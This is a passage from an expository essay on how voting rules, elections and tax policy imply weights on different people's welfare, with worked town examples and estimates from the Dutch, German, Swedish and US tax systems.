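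In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights* (2021), the economist Itai Sher agrees that the classical theory is seriously flawed because it leaves out desert and equality of opportunity. But he shows that judging reforms one small step at a time can produce inconsistent rankings. Suppose the council's weights favour a higher parking charge when library fees are low and a lower one when they are high. They also favour higher library fees when parking is expensive and lower ones when it is cheap. Starting with both low, the council could raise the parking charge, raise the library fees, lower the parking charge and lower the library fees, approving of every step and ending up where it started. This can't happen with a fixed weighted sum of utilities, because each step would have to increase the total.

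### Influence in proportion to stakes

Ann's third possible defence was that she has more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when a decision affects some people much more than others, giving everyone equal power over it is disrespectful to those it affects most, because it puts them under the control of people who are hardly affected. It also reduces everyone's control over their own life. If the whole nation voted on where each person should live, all citizens would have equal power but very little freedom. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this explains why we leave local matters to local voters and personal matters to individuals. They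 consider people's stakes in national elections similar enough to justify one vote each.

They also prove that, in a choice between two options, the one with the higher total wins if everyone votes for whichever is better for them and each person's vote has a weight equal to the difference between the options for that person. In the town, if the table's numbers measure welfare, Ann votes for the library with a weight of 1, and Ben and Cal vote for the park with weights of 1 and 0.05. The park wins by 0.05, the same margin as in the plain sum. If Ann's stake is twice the table's figure, the library wins by 2 to 1.05. The weights can also include priority for the worse off, if we measure the difference after applying g.

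Unequal influence can therefore give people's welfare equal weight. If Cal and Ann each have one vote, his stake of 0.05 counts as much as her stake of 1, so a unit of his welfare counts twenty times as much as a unit of hers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that we would still need to vote if we knew people's stakes, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. Deciding who will measure the stakes is a harder problem. When only men of property could vote, people defended the rule by saying that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that stakes have to come from a theory of social justice, and they favour an egalitarian one. That makes their proposal hard to abuse in principle, but people in a town who disagree about justice will also disagree about how many votes Ann should have.

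Mill reported Bentham's maxim with approval, but he also wanted to give educated people more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey firmly reject extra votes for competence. They argue that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, and that experts can use it to persuade voters instead.

### Who counts at all?

Every rule so far needs a list of those whose welfare counts. Leaving someone off the list is the same as giving them a weight of 0. Suppose the town's park would drain onto a farm in the next village. The farmer, Dora, has no vote in the town, and the drainage would leave her worse off by 0.1 in the table's units. The park beat the library by only 0.05, so the library wins if the council counts Dora.

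Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any being that can feel. He admitted that comparing our feelings with an animal's is even harder than comparing them with another person's, but noted that anyone who thinks animals matter faces the same difficulty. He also held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness, although our effects on future people are less certain. Equal weights don't determine how many future people there should be. Sidgwick wanted to maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness. By that standard, 150 people with an average happiness of 7 are better than 100 people with an average of 10, which many readers have found hard to accept.

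A mayor could say that her job is to look after her own town. Sidgwick himself thought that people usually do the most good by concentrating on those close to them. If Dora has a mayor too, each mayor can look after their own residents, and nobody's welfare has to count for less. But this doesn't work when Dora's mayor has no say over the first town's park, and nobody holds office on behalf of animals or people not yet born.

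Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle gives Dora some power because she has a stake. They believe it even calls for some kind of world government, because so many decisions now affect everyone. They propose trustees for people who can't vote competently. Making children wait for the vote carries no stigma, because everyone eventually reaches voting age, and adults should represent them until then. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not give parents extra votes for this. Parents may know best what their child needs this year, but they are no better than other people at judging the child's long-term political interests. So the whole electorate should act as trustee for children and future generations.

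This is a reasonable account of what voters owe to people who can't vote, but nothing makes voters act on it. Voters can run up debts for their grandchildren, who can't vote to stop them.

Animals get the least attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry covers only human beings, calls the exclusion of animals problematic and leaves the matter to future research. Giving priority to the worse off makes animals harder to include, because if a mouse's life contains much less welfare than any human life, a benefit to the mouse would count for more than an equal benefit to a very unhappy person.

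### Voting on the weights

People who disagree about the weights could vote on them. Heyd and Segal (2002) propose a two-stage vote in *Democratically Elected Aristocracies*. Citizens first decide how much each group's vote should count on a particular issue. They then vote on the issue, and officials count the votes using those weights.

Heyd and Segal consider moral questions such as abortion, where people won't trade their convictions for money or name a gamble they would find equally good. Some citizens may think women should have more say on abortion than men, even if they don't know how women will vote. Others may want equal votes, or extra weight for doctors or theologians. Each citizen's weights must average 1 across the population. If clergy are 10% of the population and lay men and lay women are 45% each, a citizen could choose weights of 1 for clergy, 2/3 for lay men and 4/3 for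 lay women.

Heyd and Segal prove that society must use the average of the citizens' weights if it meets two conditions. The first is that the result depends only on which opinions people hold, not on who holds them. The second is that if everyone multiplies a group's weight by some factor, society does the same.

In the main example, a minority of 20% will all vote Yes on some issue, and the other 80% will all vote No. The citizens hold two opinions about the weights.

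| | Share of citizens | Weight for the minority | Weight for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First opinion | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| Second opinion | 60% | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Average | | 3.44 | 0.39 |

Yes gets 0.2 × 3.44 = 0.69 and No gets 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.31, so the minority wins. Heyd and Segal compare this with a single vote in which each citizen backs whichever answer would win under their own preferred weights. Citizens with the second opinion would back No, because 0.2 × 2.4 is less than 0.8 × 0.65, and No would win by 60% to 40%. The results differ because the two-stage vote takes account of how much extra weight people want the minority to have, while the single vote counts only which answer each citizen backs.

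The model shows that citizens can set weights democratically without measuring anybody's welfare. It can't show that the weights are fair, because they are only an average of citizens' opinions. It also relies on equality from the start, since the average counts everyone's opinion equally. Heyd and Segal accept that a group can't vote on all of its own voting rules.

A majority could also abuse the scheme. Everyone who holds the second opinion belongs to the majority and will vote No. If they know that their generosity will lose them the vote, they can claim to want a weight of 0 for the minority and 1.25 for themselves. The average weights then become 2 for the minority and 0.75 for the majority, and No wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If every group gives all the weight to itself, everyone's average weight is exactly 1, as in an ordinary majority vote. The minority does worst if it is fair-minded and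 the majority isn't. If the 20% ask for equal weights while the 80% give everything to themselves, each member of the minority gets 0.2 of a vote and each member of the majority gets 1.2.

Heyd and Segal mostly set strategic voting aside. They forbid negative weights, partly because these would tempt people to vote against their own views, but a weight of 0 is enough to silence a group. They acknowledge that sorting citizens into categories may stigmatise them. They present the model as an ideal, not an electoral reform. They would not use it to elect representatives or to decide who belongs to the society, so it could not give Dora standing. They leave open whether some matters, such as human rights, should never go to a vote. A town that adopted the scheme would need to exclude such matters from the vote or guarantee every resident a minimum weight, and it would have to protect that rule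 from the same majority.

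## What weights does an election give people?

In most towns, each resident casts one vote for a candidate rather than voting on weights, and the candidates decide what to offer. Equal votes don't give everyone's welfare equal weight, because a vote counts the same however much the voter has at stake. How much the weights differ depends on how voters choose and what the candidates want.

### The voter in the middle

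Suppose five residents have to set the yearly budget for parks. Their ideal budgets are £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £90,000 and £100,000, and each prefers a budget closer to their own ideal. Two candidates who care only about winning each promise a budget. A promise of £30,000 beats any higher one because the three residents with the lowest ideals prefer it, and it beats any lower one because the three with the highest ideals prefer it. Both candidates therefore promise £30,000, the ideal of the voter in the middle.

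Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, credits this median voter theorem to Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs. He reports that it also holds for candidates who care about the budget and not about office, if one wants to spend more than the median voter and the other wants to spend less. A candidate who promises the budget she wants will lose to an opponent who moves closer to the median.

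To compare a budget of 30 with the budget that is best under equal weights, we need to know how much each resident loses under each. We assume a resident's loss is the square of the distance between the budget and their ideal, in units that mean the same for everyone.

| Resident's ideal | Loss if the budget is 30 | Loss if the budget is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 100 | 900 |
| 30 | 0 | 400 |
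| 90 | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Total | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The total is smallest at 50, the mean of the five ideals. The result under majority rule doesn't depend on how far the two highest ideals are above 30. If the last resident wanted 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise to 230, but the median would still be 30. A planner who gave the first three residents a weight of 1 each would choose 30 only if the other two had weights of about 0.23 each.

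This result depends on squaring the distances. If the loss is the distance itself, the total loss is 160 at a budget of 30 and 180 at 50, and the median is the best choice. Maaser and Napel (2012), in *The Mean Voter, the Median Voter, and Welfare-maximizing Voting Weights*, connect the two cases to people's attitudes to risk. With plain distances, a resident is indifferent between a budget 20 away from their ideal and a coin toss between budgets 10 and 30 away. With squared distances, the resident prefers the certain budget. Residents vote the same way in both cases, so their votes don't show whether the median voter's budget is also the best one under equal weights.

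### Candidates who can't predict votes

The median voter theorem requires policies to lie on a line. If Ann, Ben and Cal have to divide £90, there is no middle position. A candidate who promises £30 each loses to an opponent who offers Ann and Ben £45 each and Cal nothing. A promise of £50 to Ann and £40 to Cal then beats that offer, and so on without end. Duggan reports that when policies have several dimensions, any policy can be beaten by another under nearly every pattern of preferences.

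One solution is to assume that candidates can't predict votes exactly. Voters also care about a candidate's party or personality, and the candidates know only roughly how much. In the standard model, a resident votes for candidate A if their utility from A's policy minus their utility from B's is at least as large as their bias towards B, which is negative if they lean towards A.

In the parks example, suppose A promises 50, B promises 30, and each resident's bias is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 on the scale of the squared losses. The resident at 10 loses 1,200 more under A's budget than under B's, which lowers their chance of voting for A by 1,200/20,000, or 6 percentage points, from 50% to 44%. The resident at 100 loses 2,400 less under A's budget, so their chance of voting for A rises from 50% to 62%. The five residents' chances are 44%, 46%, 48%, 60% and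 62%, so A can expect 2.6 of the five votes. The mean now does better than the median because a strong preference is more likely than a weak one to overcome a bias.

The same reasoning gives the weights in general. Suppose a small change in A's policy raises the first resident's utility by δ₁, the second's by δ₂, and so on, with negative numbers for losses. The change wins over the first resident only if that resident was just short of voting for A. The probability of this is about f₁δ₁, where f₁ is the density of the resident's bias at the point where the two candidates are equally attractive. So A's expected vote changes by about

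f₁δ₁ + f₂δ₂ + … + fₙδₙ.

A adjusts the policy until no possible change makes this sum positive. A planner who wanted to maximise f₁u₁ + … + fₙuₙ would choose the same policy. The densities are therefore the candidate's implied weights, even if the candidate doesn't consider anyone's welfare. B faces the same problem and chooses the same policy. A group's density is high when it has many swing voters.

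Lindbeck and Weibull (1987) use this model in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* to study how parties divide money between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size share a budget of 90, everyone's utility is the logarithm of what they receive, and the first group has twice the density of swing voters. The first group's weight is then 2 and the second's is 1. If the first group gets x, giving it slightly more raises the weighted sum at a rate of 2/x, and taking that money from the second group lowers the sum at a rate of 1/(90 − x). The sum is largest when these rates are equal, so the first group gets 60 and the second gets 30. Equal weights would give each group 45.

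If every group has the same density, Lindbeck and Weibull show that the parties choose the same incomes as "an omnipotent Benthamite government". Otherwise, groups that are loyal to a party get less weight. In one common version of the model, a voter's density is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they would back party A if both parties had the same policies. The density is therefore 0.25 for a group that splits evenly and 0.09 for a group that backs one party by 90% to 10%.

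Suppose 90% of the poor back one party, 90% of the rich back the other, and middle-income voters split evenly. If the groups are equal in size, utility is logarithmic and the average income is £30,000, both parties promise taxes and transfers that leave middle-income voters with about £52,300 each and everyone else with about £18,800. Lindbeck and Weibull describe this kind of result as an extreme form of what the economist George Stigler called Director's law. It is extreme partly because their model treats pre-tax incomes as fixed, so the rich earn just as much however heavily the parties tax them.

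### What the densities measure

Like the weights from a bargain, the densities adjust to the unit in which each person's utility is measured, and they combine a conversion rate between units with the person's importance. Ann's group may have a low density because the policy hardly affects its members, or because they are so attached to a party that they would accept a lot of harm before switching. The candidates don't distinguish between these cases, although a fair observer would.

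Economists often call the result with equal densities the utilitarian optimum. Duggan avoids the term. He says equal densities give us a way to compare voters' utilities, but that there is "no special moral basis" for it. We could always make the densities equal by choosing a suitable unit of utility for each person, and the election would then maximise an unweighted sum of utilities by definition.

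We can also describe the same election as maximising a product. Suppose each voter chooses between two policies with probabilities proportional to the utilities they would get from them. One policy gives Ann 9 and Ben 1, and the other gives them 4 each. Ann votes for the second policy with probability 4/13 and Ben with probability 4/5, so it receives an average of 1.11 of the two votes, although its total utility is lower, at 8 rather than 10. Coughlin and Nitzan proved in *Electoral outcomes with probabilistic voting and Nash social welfare maxima* (1981) that candidates competing for such voters choose the policy with the largest product of utilities. This is Nash's bargaining solution with a disagreement point of 0, although the voters do not bargain. Duggan points out that if we replace the utilities with their logarithms, the product becomes a sum and we return to the earlier model.

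The model's result also fails when voters are too predictable. If the biases in the parks example lay between −1 and 1, the residents would vote almost entirely on the budget, and a promise of 30 would beat a promise of 50 by three votes to two. *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections*, by Jeffrey Banks and John Duggan, proves that no pair of promises is then stable. The candidates have to vary their promises unpredictably, and nearly all of these promises are close to the median. Candidates therefore have a reason to settle on the mean only if voters care a good deal about things other than the budget.

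### Winners who do what they want

The candidates in these models will promise anything to win votes, and they keep their promises. Osborne and Slivinski (1996), in *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, and Besley and Coate (1995), in *An Economic Model of Representative Democracy*, independently proposed models in which any citizen can stand for election at a cost, and the winner carries out her own favourite policy. Voters know this, so they don't believe promises to do anything else. A selfish winner gives herself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0, but the threat that others will stand limits who can win.

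Suppose the residents' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each resident's loss is the distance between the budget and their ideal. Running for office is as bad for a resident as having the budget move 10 further from their ideal, and winning brings no reward except choosing the budget. Osborne and Slivinski's results then imply that a candidate can run unopposed only if her ideal is between 45 and 55. If someone at 40 were the only candidate, a resident at 59 could run and win. That would bring the budget 19 closer to the resident's ideal, which outweighs the loss of 10 from running.

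An election can also have two candidates, at equal distances on either side of 50. If one were closer to 50, the other would be sure to lose and so wouldn't run. The candidates must be at least 20 apart, because running costs 10 and gives each only an even chance of replacing the other's policy with their own. They can't be further out than about 17 and 83. If they were, someone at 50 could enter and win with the votes of the residents in the middle.

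When the candidates are as far apart as possible, the vote is tied and the budget is either 17 or 83. Residents are then on average 36 away from their ideal budget, compared with 25 if the budget were 50. If loss is measured as the square of that distance, the average loss is about 2.3 times as high as it would be at 50.

Besley and Coate prove that if all citizens are equally able and nobody dislikes holding office, no policy would make everyone better off than the winner's policy does. This guarantee is weak, since any change would make the winner worse off. Even a mayor who kept the whole budget for herself would satisfy it. Their result about a mayor who divides a fixed sum of money is more encouraging. A selfish winner would keep it all and an altruist would divide it equally, so everyone except the selfish candidate prefers the altruist. If the cost of running is low enough and the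 town has at least two altruists, one altruist runs unopposed in every equilibrium where people don't choose at random whether to run. The town then gets a mayor who gives everyone equal weight, even if most voters are selfish.

Besley and Coate warn against reading too much into this, because leaders can also favour particular groups. In their model, the largest group can even lose almost every time. Suppose a town has rich, middle-class and poor residents, and the middle class is the largest group but not a majority. The town can provide good public health care, basic care or none. The poor like basic care best and no care least. The rich like no care best and good care least. The middle class likes good care best and basic care least, because it would pay for basic care without using it.

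In the equilibrium that Besley and Coate study, a poor candidate always runs. A rich candidate could beat her, since the middle class also prefers no care to basic care. But if a middle-class candidate also ran, the vote would split three ways and the middle-class candidate would win with good care, which the rich like least. So the rich candidate hardly ever runs when the cost of running is low, and the town almost always gets basic care, the middle class's last choice.

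### How bad can the winner be?

Computer scientists have studied how much worse an election's winner can be than the best candidate. They represent voters and candidates as points, and a voter's loss is the distance from the voter to the winner. The distortion is the winner's average distance from the voters divided by the best candidate's.

*Of the People* (Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe, 2017) gives an example on a line from left to right. Just under half of the voters are at −1, and just over half are slightly to the right of 0. The candidates are at −1 and 1. The voters near 0 are slightly closer to the candidate at 1, so that candidate wins. The average voter is 1.5 away from the winner and only 0.5 away from the loser, so the distortion is 3.

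With two candidates, the winner's average distance from the voters can be at most three times the loser's. Let D be the distance between the candidates. At least half of the voters are closer to the winner, so each of them is at least D/2 from the loser, and the loser's average distance is at least D/4. These voters are no worse off with the winner. Each of the others is worse off by at most D, so the winner's average distance exceeds the loser's by at most D/2, which is at most twice the loser's average distance.

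Cheng and colleagues attribute the high distortion in their example to the winner holding a position that no voter holds. They therefore study elections in which both candidates are drawn at random, either from the voters or from some other population. The last two rows of the table give the average distortion over all possible draws, for the worst arrangement of voters and candidates.

| Where the two candidates come from | Worst case on a line | Worst case for any distances |
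|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 3 | 3 |
| A random draw from another population | 2 | 2 |
| A random draw from the voters | 1.17 | Between 1.5 and just under 2 |

The worst case for representative candidates on a line is similar to the first example. About 50% of the voters are at −1, 29% are slightly to the right of 0 and 21% are at 1. The wrong candidate wins only if the draw picks one candidate from each end. This happens about 21% of the time and gives a distortion of 1.83, so the average distortion is 1.17. With more voters at 1, this contest would happen more often but do less harm, because more people would be happy with the winner.

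With more complicated distances, a close-knit group can lose out. Suppose just under half of the voters agree on everything. The rest, the outsiders, disagree almost as much with one another as with the group, so each slightly prefers any other outsider to a member of the group. An outsider then always beats a group member, even though the average voter is twice as far from the outsider as from the group member. Such contests make up half of all draws, which gives the average of 1.5 in the table. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this is the worst case but have not proved it.

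Real candidates choose whether to stand, so they may be less representative than a random draw. The bounds also depend on treating losses as distances on a common scale. If two candidates are far apart, a voter who is nearly indifferent between them must be far from both, so the model rules out a majority that hardly cares who wins.

Without that assumption, there is no bound. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) describes 100 voters who split evenly between options *a* and *b*. Supporters of *a* get a utility of 1 from *a* and 0 from *b*, while supporters of *b* get 0 from *a* and 100 from *b*. If *a* wins the tie, total utility is one-hundredth of what it would have been under *b*, and we can make the gap as large as we like by raising the utility that supporters of *b* get from *b*.

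Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale limits distortion, but only weakly. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that when each voter's utilities add up to 1 and a rule picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of options. Their own rule picks the winner by lottery, and its distortion grows only with the square root of that number. It has the same guarantee when everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1. The rule borrows methods for choosing representative committees, because giving a large group's favourites little chance of winning can greatly reduce total welfare if that group cares the most.

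### Voters who think of others

Flanigan and colleagues change the voters instead of the voting rule. A public-spirited voter judges an option by

(1 − γ) × own utility + γ × average utility of all voters,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the voter's public spirit. In the example with 100 voters, the average utility is 0.5 for a and 50 for b. A supporter of a then gives a score of 1 − 0.5γ to a and 50γ to b, and switches to b if γ is above about 0.02.

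When public-spirited voters reject an option that would be much better for the town, they must get a lot of utility from the other one, which limits how bad the winner can be. With two options, the loser's total utility can be at most 19 times the winner's if everyone has a γ of at least 0.1, and at most three times the winner's if everyone has a γ of at least 0.5.

With more options, the voting rule matters too. Under plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, the worst-case distortion still grows in proportion to the number of options. Under Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes, it stays below a fixed limit regardless of the number of options. Flanigan and colleagues prove that Copeland's rule keeps a fixed limit even if up to half of voters are entirely selfish.

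These results concern the worst case, and more public spirit can still make the result of a particular election worse. Voters also need to know how much each option matters to other people, a comparison that Robbins thought required a value judgment. Flanigan and colleagues allow for mistakes and find that the limits get worse only gradually as the mistakes grow. They hope that discussions such as citizens' assemblies will make voters better informed and more public-spirited. If voters can learn what is best for everyone, an official could presumably learn it too and choose that option. Flanigan and colleagues reply that people could see this as illegitimate, because in a democracy the voters should decide how much weight to give the common good.

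### How many votes should a large district have?

Many elected officials share power with a council of representatives from other places. Barberà and Jackson (2006) show in *On the Weights of Nations* that giving each representative votes in proportion to population can lower total welfare, even though it may seem the obvious way to count everyone equally.

In their example, two villages have one resident each and a third has three. The residents choose between two options, and each resident is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others. Each resident gets 1 if their preferred option wins and −1 if it loses. Each village's representative votes with the majority of its residents. If the representatives have 1, 1 and 3 votes, the large village always decides the outcome. If they have one vote each, any two villages can outvote the third.

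| | Chance that a minority gets its way | Expected utility, small-village resident | Expected utility, large-village resident | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to population | 6 in 32 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One vote per village | 2 in 32 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| All five residents vote directly | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.875 |

Barberà and Jackson prove that a representative's vote should be weighted by the expected net gain (gains minus losses) to the people represented when the decision goes the representative's way. In the large village, there is a 1/4 chance that all three residents agree, for a net gain of 3, and a 3/4 chance that they split two to one, for a net gain of 1. The expected net gain is 1.5, so the weights should be 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two villages still beat the third, as they do with one vote each. The rule gives the highest total a council can achieve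 here, but a resident of a small village gets twice as much from it as a resident of the large one.

The same formula works for large populations. If 10,000 people choose independently between two options, the larger side will be ahead by about 80 people on average. With 40,000 people, the average lead is about 160. A district with four times as many people should therefore have only twice as many votes, so votes should be proportional to the square root of the population.

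Lionel Penrose had reached a square root rule in 1946 for a different reason. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the result. A single vote can break a tie about 0.8% of the time in a district of 10,000, and about 0.4% of the time in a district of 40,000. To make up for this, the larger district's representative needs twice the chance of being decisive in the council. Penrose's rule applies to this chance, which isn't always proportional to the representative's number of votes. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* gives another reason for square root weights: they minimize the expected gap between the council's vote and the popular vote.

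All these arguments assume that neighbours' preferences are independent. If everyone in a district works at the same factory, they may all gain or lose together, and the expected net gain is then proportional to population. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into blocks of people who always agree. If the blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and the square root rule is best. If every country has the same number of blocks, votes should be proportional to population.

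Barberà and Jackson match these two cases to rival proposals for the Council of the European Union. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less than their proportional share of votes, while a convention on a European constitution proposed proportional votes in 2003. Which was better for total welfare depends on how much people in the same country agree.

Maaser and Napel ran computer simulations of councils that choose a policy on a line, such as a tax rate, where each representative wants what the median voter at home wants. When voters' preferences were independent, the square root rule gave the highest total welfare. When people in the same district wanted similar things, proportional votes did best if each person's loss grew in line with the distance between the policy and what they wanted. If losses grew with the square of that distance, total welfare was still highest when large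 districts had less than their proportional share of votes.

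## How far do elected officials' priorities lie from a fair weighting?

In models of elections, a politician's implied weights follow from assumptions about voters and candidates. We can also estimate the weights from what politicians propose. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) estimates them from the tax plans of four Dutch parties. All four, from socialists to conservatives, gave the most weight to people on middle incomes and almost none to the rich.

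### From a tax rate to a weight

Economists who study optimal taxation usually start with a weight for each income group and calculate the best tax system. The inverse-optimum method works backwards from a tax system to the weights that would make it the best one. These weights apply to money, so a party that gives a group a weight of 0.5 values an extra euro for that group as much as 50 cents of public money.

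Suppose a party wants a tax rate of 50% on income above €60,000. In the Dutch data, people above this threshold earn about €87,800 on average, so €27,800 of their income is taxed at the top rate. We can work out the weight the party gives these people by asking what would happen if it raised the rate to 51%.

1. If nobody changed their behaviour, the average top earner would pay €278 more.
2. Top earners would keep 49 cents of each extra euro instead of 50, which is 2% less. Jacobs and colleagues assume an elasticity of about 0.25, meaning that taxable income falls by 0.25% when people keep 1% less. Income would therefore fall by 0.5%, or €439.
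3. The government would lose about half of that €439 in tax, or €220.
4. The government would gain only €58, while the top earner would be €278 worse off. (The lost earnings add almost nothing to the harm, because people who cut back get free time that is worth about as much to them as the pay they would have kept.)

If the party thinks 50% is exactly right, it must consider €278 lost by a top earner to be as important as €58 gained by the public purse. The weight is therefore 58/278, or 0.21. In general, if we ignore the small effect of being poorer on how much people work, the weight on top earners is

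1 − a × e × t/(1 − t),

where t is the tax rate, e is the elasticity and a describes how quickly high incomes thin out. In the Netherlands a is 3.16. The weight falls to 0 at a rate of about 56%, which is the rate that raises the most revenue. A party that chose a higher rate would be giving up revenue to make the rich worse off, so their weight would be negative.

At lower incomes, a €1 tax cut for people in a narrow income band gives people just below the band a reason to earn more and people just above it a reason to earn less. If there are more people just above the band than just below it, or if they pay higher tax rates, the government loses more from the second group than it gains from the first. The tax cut might then cost the government €1.20. A party content with its plan must think €1 for these people is worth exactly €1.20 of public money, so it gives them a weight of 1.2.

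### Four Dutch tax plans

The Netherlands suits this method because its parties publish unusually detailed plans. Before every national election since 1986, the official forecaster, CPB, has calculated how the parties' programmes would affect public finances, the economy and incomes. Parties take part voluntarily. Their programmes matter after the election, since the parties had already announced 92% of the measures in the 2012 coalition agreement.

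Jacobs and colleagues used the plans for the 2002 election. They applied CPB's tax calculator to a sample of 29,229 employees, raising each wage by 3% to see how much of the rise the employee would keep after taxes and lost benefits. They took the elasticities from CPB's model, so they used the same information about people's responses as the parties had.

The plans differed in ways voters would recognise. The Socialist Party (SP) wanted to raise benefits by 5% and add a top rate of 72% on income above €213,358. The Labour Party (PvdA) wanted to withdraw a tax credit from people with higher incomes. The Christian Democrats (CDA) proposed giving low-income families more help with the costs of health care and children. The conservative-liberal VVD wanted to cut the top rate by three percentage points.

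Under the existing tax system, the weights rose with income up to about the 25th percentile and stayed high until about the 50th, an income of around €30,000. They then mostly fell and were slightly negative at the top. People without jobs had only slightly more weight than the working poor.

All four parties' plans implied weights with roughly this shape. As expected, the left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties did. But the SP's plan also increased the advantage in weight that people near the middle had over the working poor, while the CDA's and the VVD's plans reduced it.

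Jacobs and colleagues measured how far each party departed from the existing weights by comparing the variance of its departures with the variance of the existing weights across incomes. Variances are averages of squares, which makes small departures look even smaller, so the last column of the table gives the same comparison in standard deviations.

| Party | Seats won in 2002, out of 150 | Departure from existing weights (variance) | Departure from existing weights (standard deviation) |
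|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 9 | 13.6% | 37% |
| PvdA | 23 | 2.5% | 16% |
| CDA | 43 | 5.1% | 23% |
| VVD | 24 | 1.8% | 13% |

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the parties hardly deviate from the existing system. That seems right for the VVD and the PvdA. The SP did depart from it, by more than a third of the typical variation between incomes under the existing system, but it was the smallest of the four parties.

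### Are these weights fair?

Suppose again that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. An extra euro then adds twice as much to the welfare of a worker with half a middle earner's disposable income as to the middle earner's, so equal weights on welfare would give the poorer worker's euro twice the weight. The parties gave it less weight than the middle earner's euro, so in effect they counted the middle earner's welfare more than twice as much as the poorer worker's.

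The parties also gave rich people less weight than they would get if everyone's welfare counted equally. By that standard, someone with four times a middle earner's disposable income should get a quarter of the middle earner's weight, but the parties gave them zero. Giving some priority to the worse off would justify part of the difference.

Low earnings don't always mean a low standard of living, since many low earners in the data have a partner who earns more. But when Jacobs and colleagues looked separately at single people and single parents, they still found that weights rose from low to middle incomes. They call this pattern "completely robust" across household types, though their appendix reports an exception for second earners with children. The pattern also holds if the elasticities are 50% higher or lower.

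The negative weights at the top are less certain. A tax rate that implies a weight of 0 with an elasticity of 0.25 implies a weight of 0.5 if the elasticity is half as large. The parties may also not have known that higher top rates would lose revenue. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016), an earlier version of the study, notes that CPB reported the plans' budget effects without counting changes in behaviour, so in its figures a higher top rate always raised money.

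Even accurate weights wouldn't show what the parties believed was fair. Jacobs and colleagues call them political weights because they combine a party's convictions with its wish to win votes and join a coalition. Middle-income voters are numerous, so a party could favour them without thinking they deserve it. And if a party keeps taxes on low wages down because it thinks work is good for people, the method would underestimate how much the party cares about the poor.

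Some of the weights are probably unintended. The SP planned to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, which produces a spike in its weights. It seems likely that the party wanted a simple cut-off and didn't consider that this implied caring much more about families just below €90,000 than about families just above it.

The parties may also look similar because the method treats everything a party leaves alone as something it chose. A party with four years in office and coalition partners to persuade may leave most of the tax system unchanged even if it dislikes that system. Its estimated weights will then be close to those implied by the existing system, whatever the party believes.

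### Weights in other countries

One way to avoid this last problem is to look only at the changes a party proposes. Bierbrauer, Blömer and colleagues (2024), in *A reform-oriented approach to political parties' revealed social preferences*, did this for more than 300 proposals by Germany's five largest parties between 1990 and 2021. They divided each proposal's net cost to the government by its value to the people who would benefit. If a tax cut is worth €100 million to taxpayers but costs the government only €80 million, because people respond by earning more, the taxpayers' weight is 0.8. They assumed an elasticity of 0.25, close to the Dutch one, but got a different result. The German parties broadly gave higher weights to low earners and did not specifically favour the middle.

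The German method has a weakness of its own, because the ratio is about the same whether a party wants to cut a tax or raise it. A party that proposes the tax cut in the example presumably thinks the taxpayers' weight should be at least 0.8, while one that proposes raising the tax presumably thinks it should be at most 0.8. The method records 0.8 for both, which hides their disagreement. German parties disagree about who should gain. ZEW's *Who would benefit from the parties’ relief plans*, an analysis by a research institute in Mannheim, found that the tax cuts proposed by the FDP, CDU/CSU and AfD for the 2025 election would mainly benefit people on higher incomes, while the plans of the SPD, the Greens, the Left and the BSW would mainly benefit those on low and middle incomes.

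Swedish tax policy looks more like the Dutch plans. *Political Preferences for Redistribution in Sweden* (2016) estimates weights for 1971 to 2012 that are high for people without work, low for low earners and highest among earners around the median. The weights for top earners are always negative, and most negative in the 1970s and 1980s, when taxes were high.

The United States differs most at the top of the income distribution. In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016) assumed an elasticity of 0.3 and found that the top 1% had a weight above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, compared with a population average of 1. The weight was much lower in 1980, before a 1986 reform cut the top rate on earned income from 50% to 28%.

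If welfare rose with the logarithm of income and everyone's welfare counted equally, an extra dollar for someone on the top 1%'s average income in 2007 would have about 4% of the weight of an extra dollar for the median family. A dollar for someone on $60,000 would have a third of the weight of a dollar for someone on $20,000. But the weights implied by American tax policy were nearly flat up to the 80th percentile of income, so the policy gave the richer person's welfare about three times as much weight as the poorer person's.

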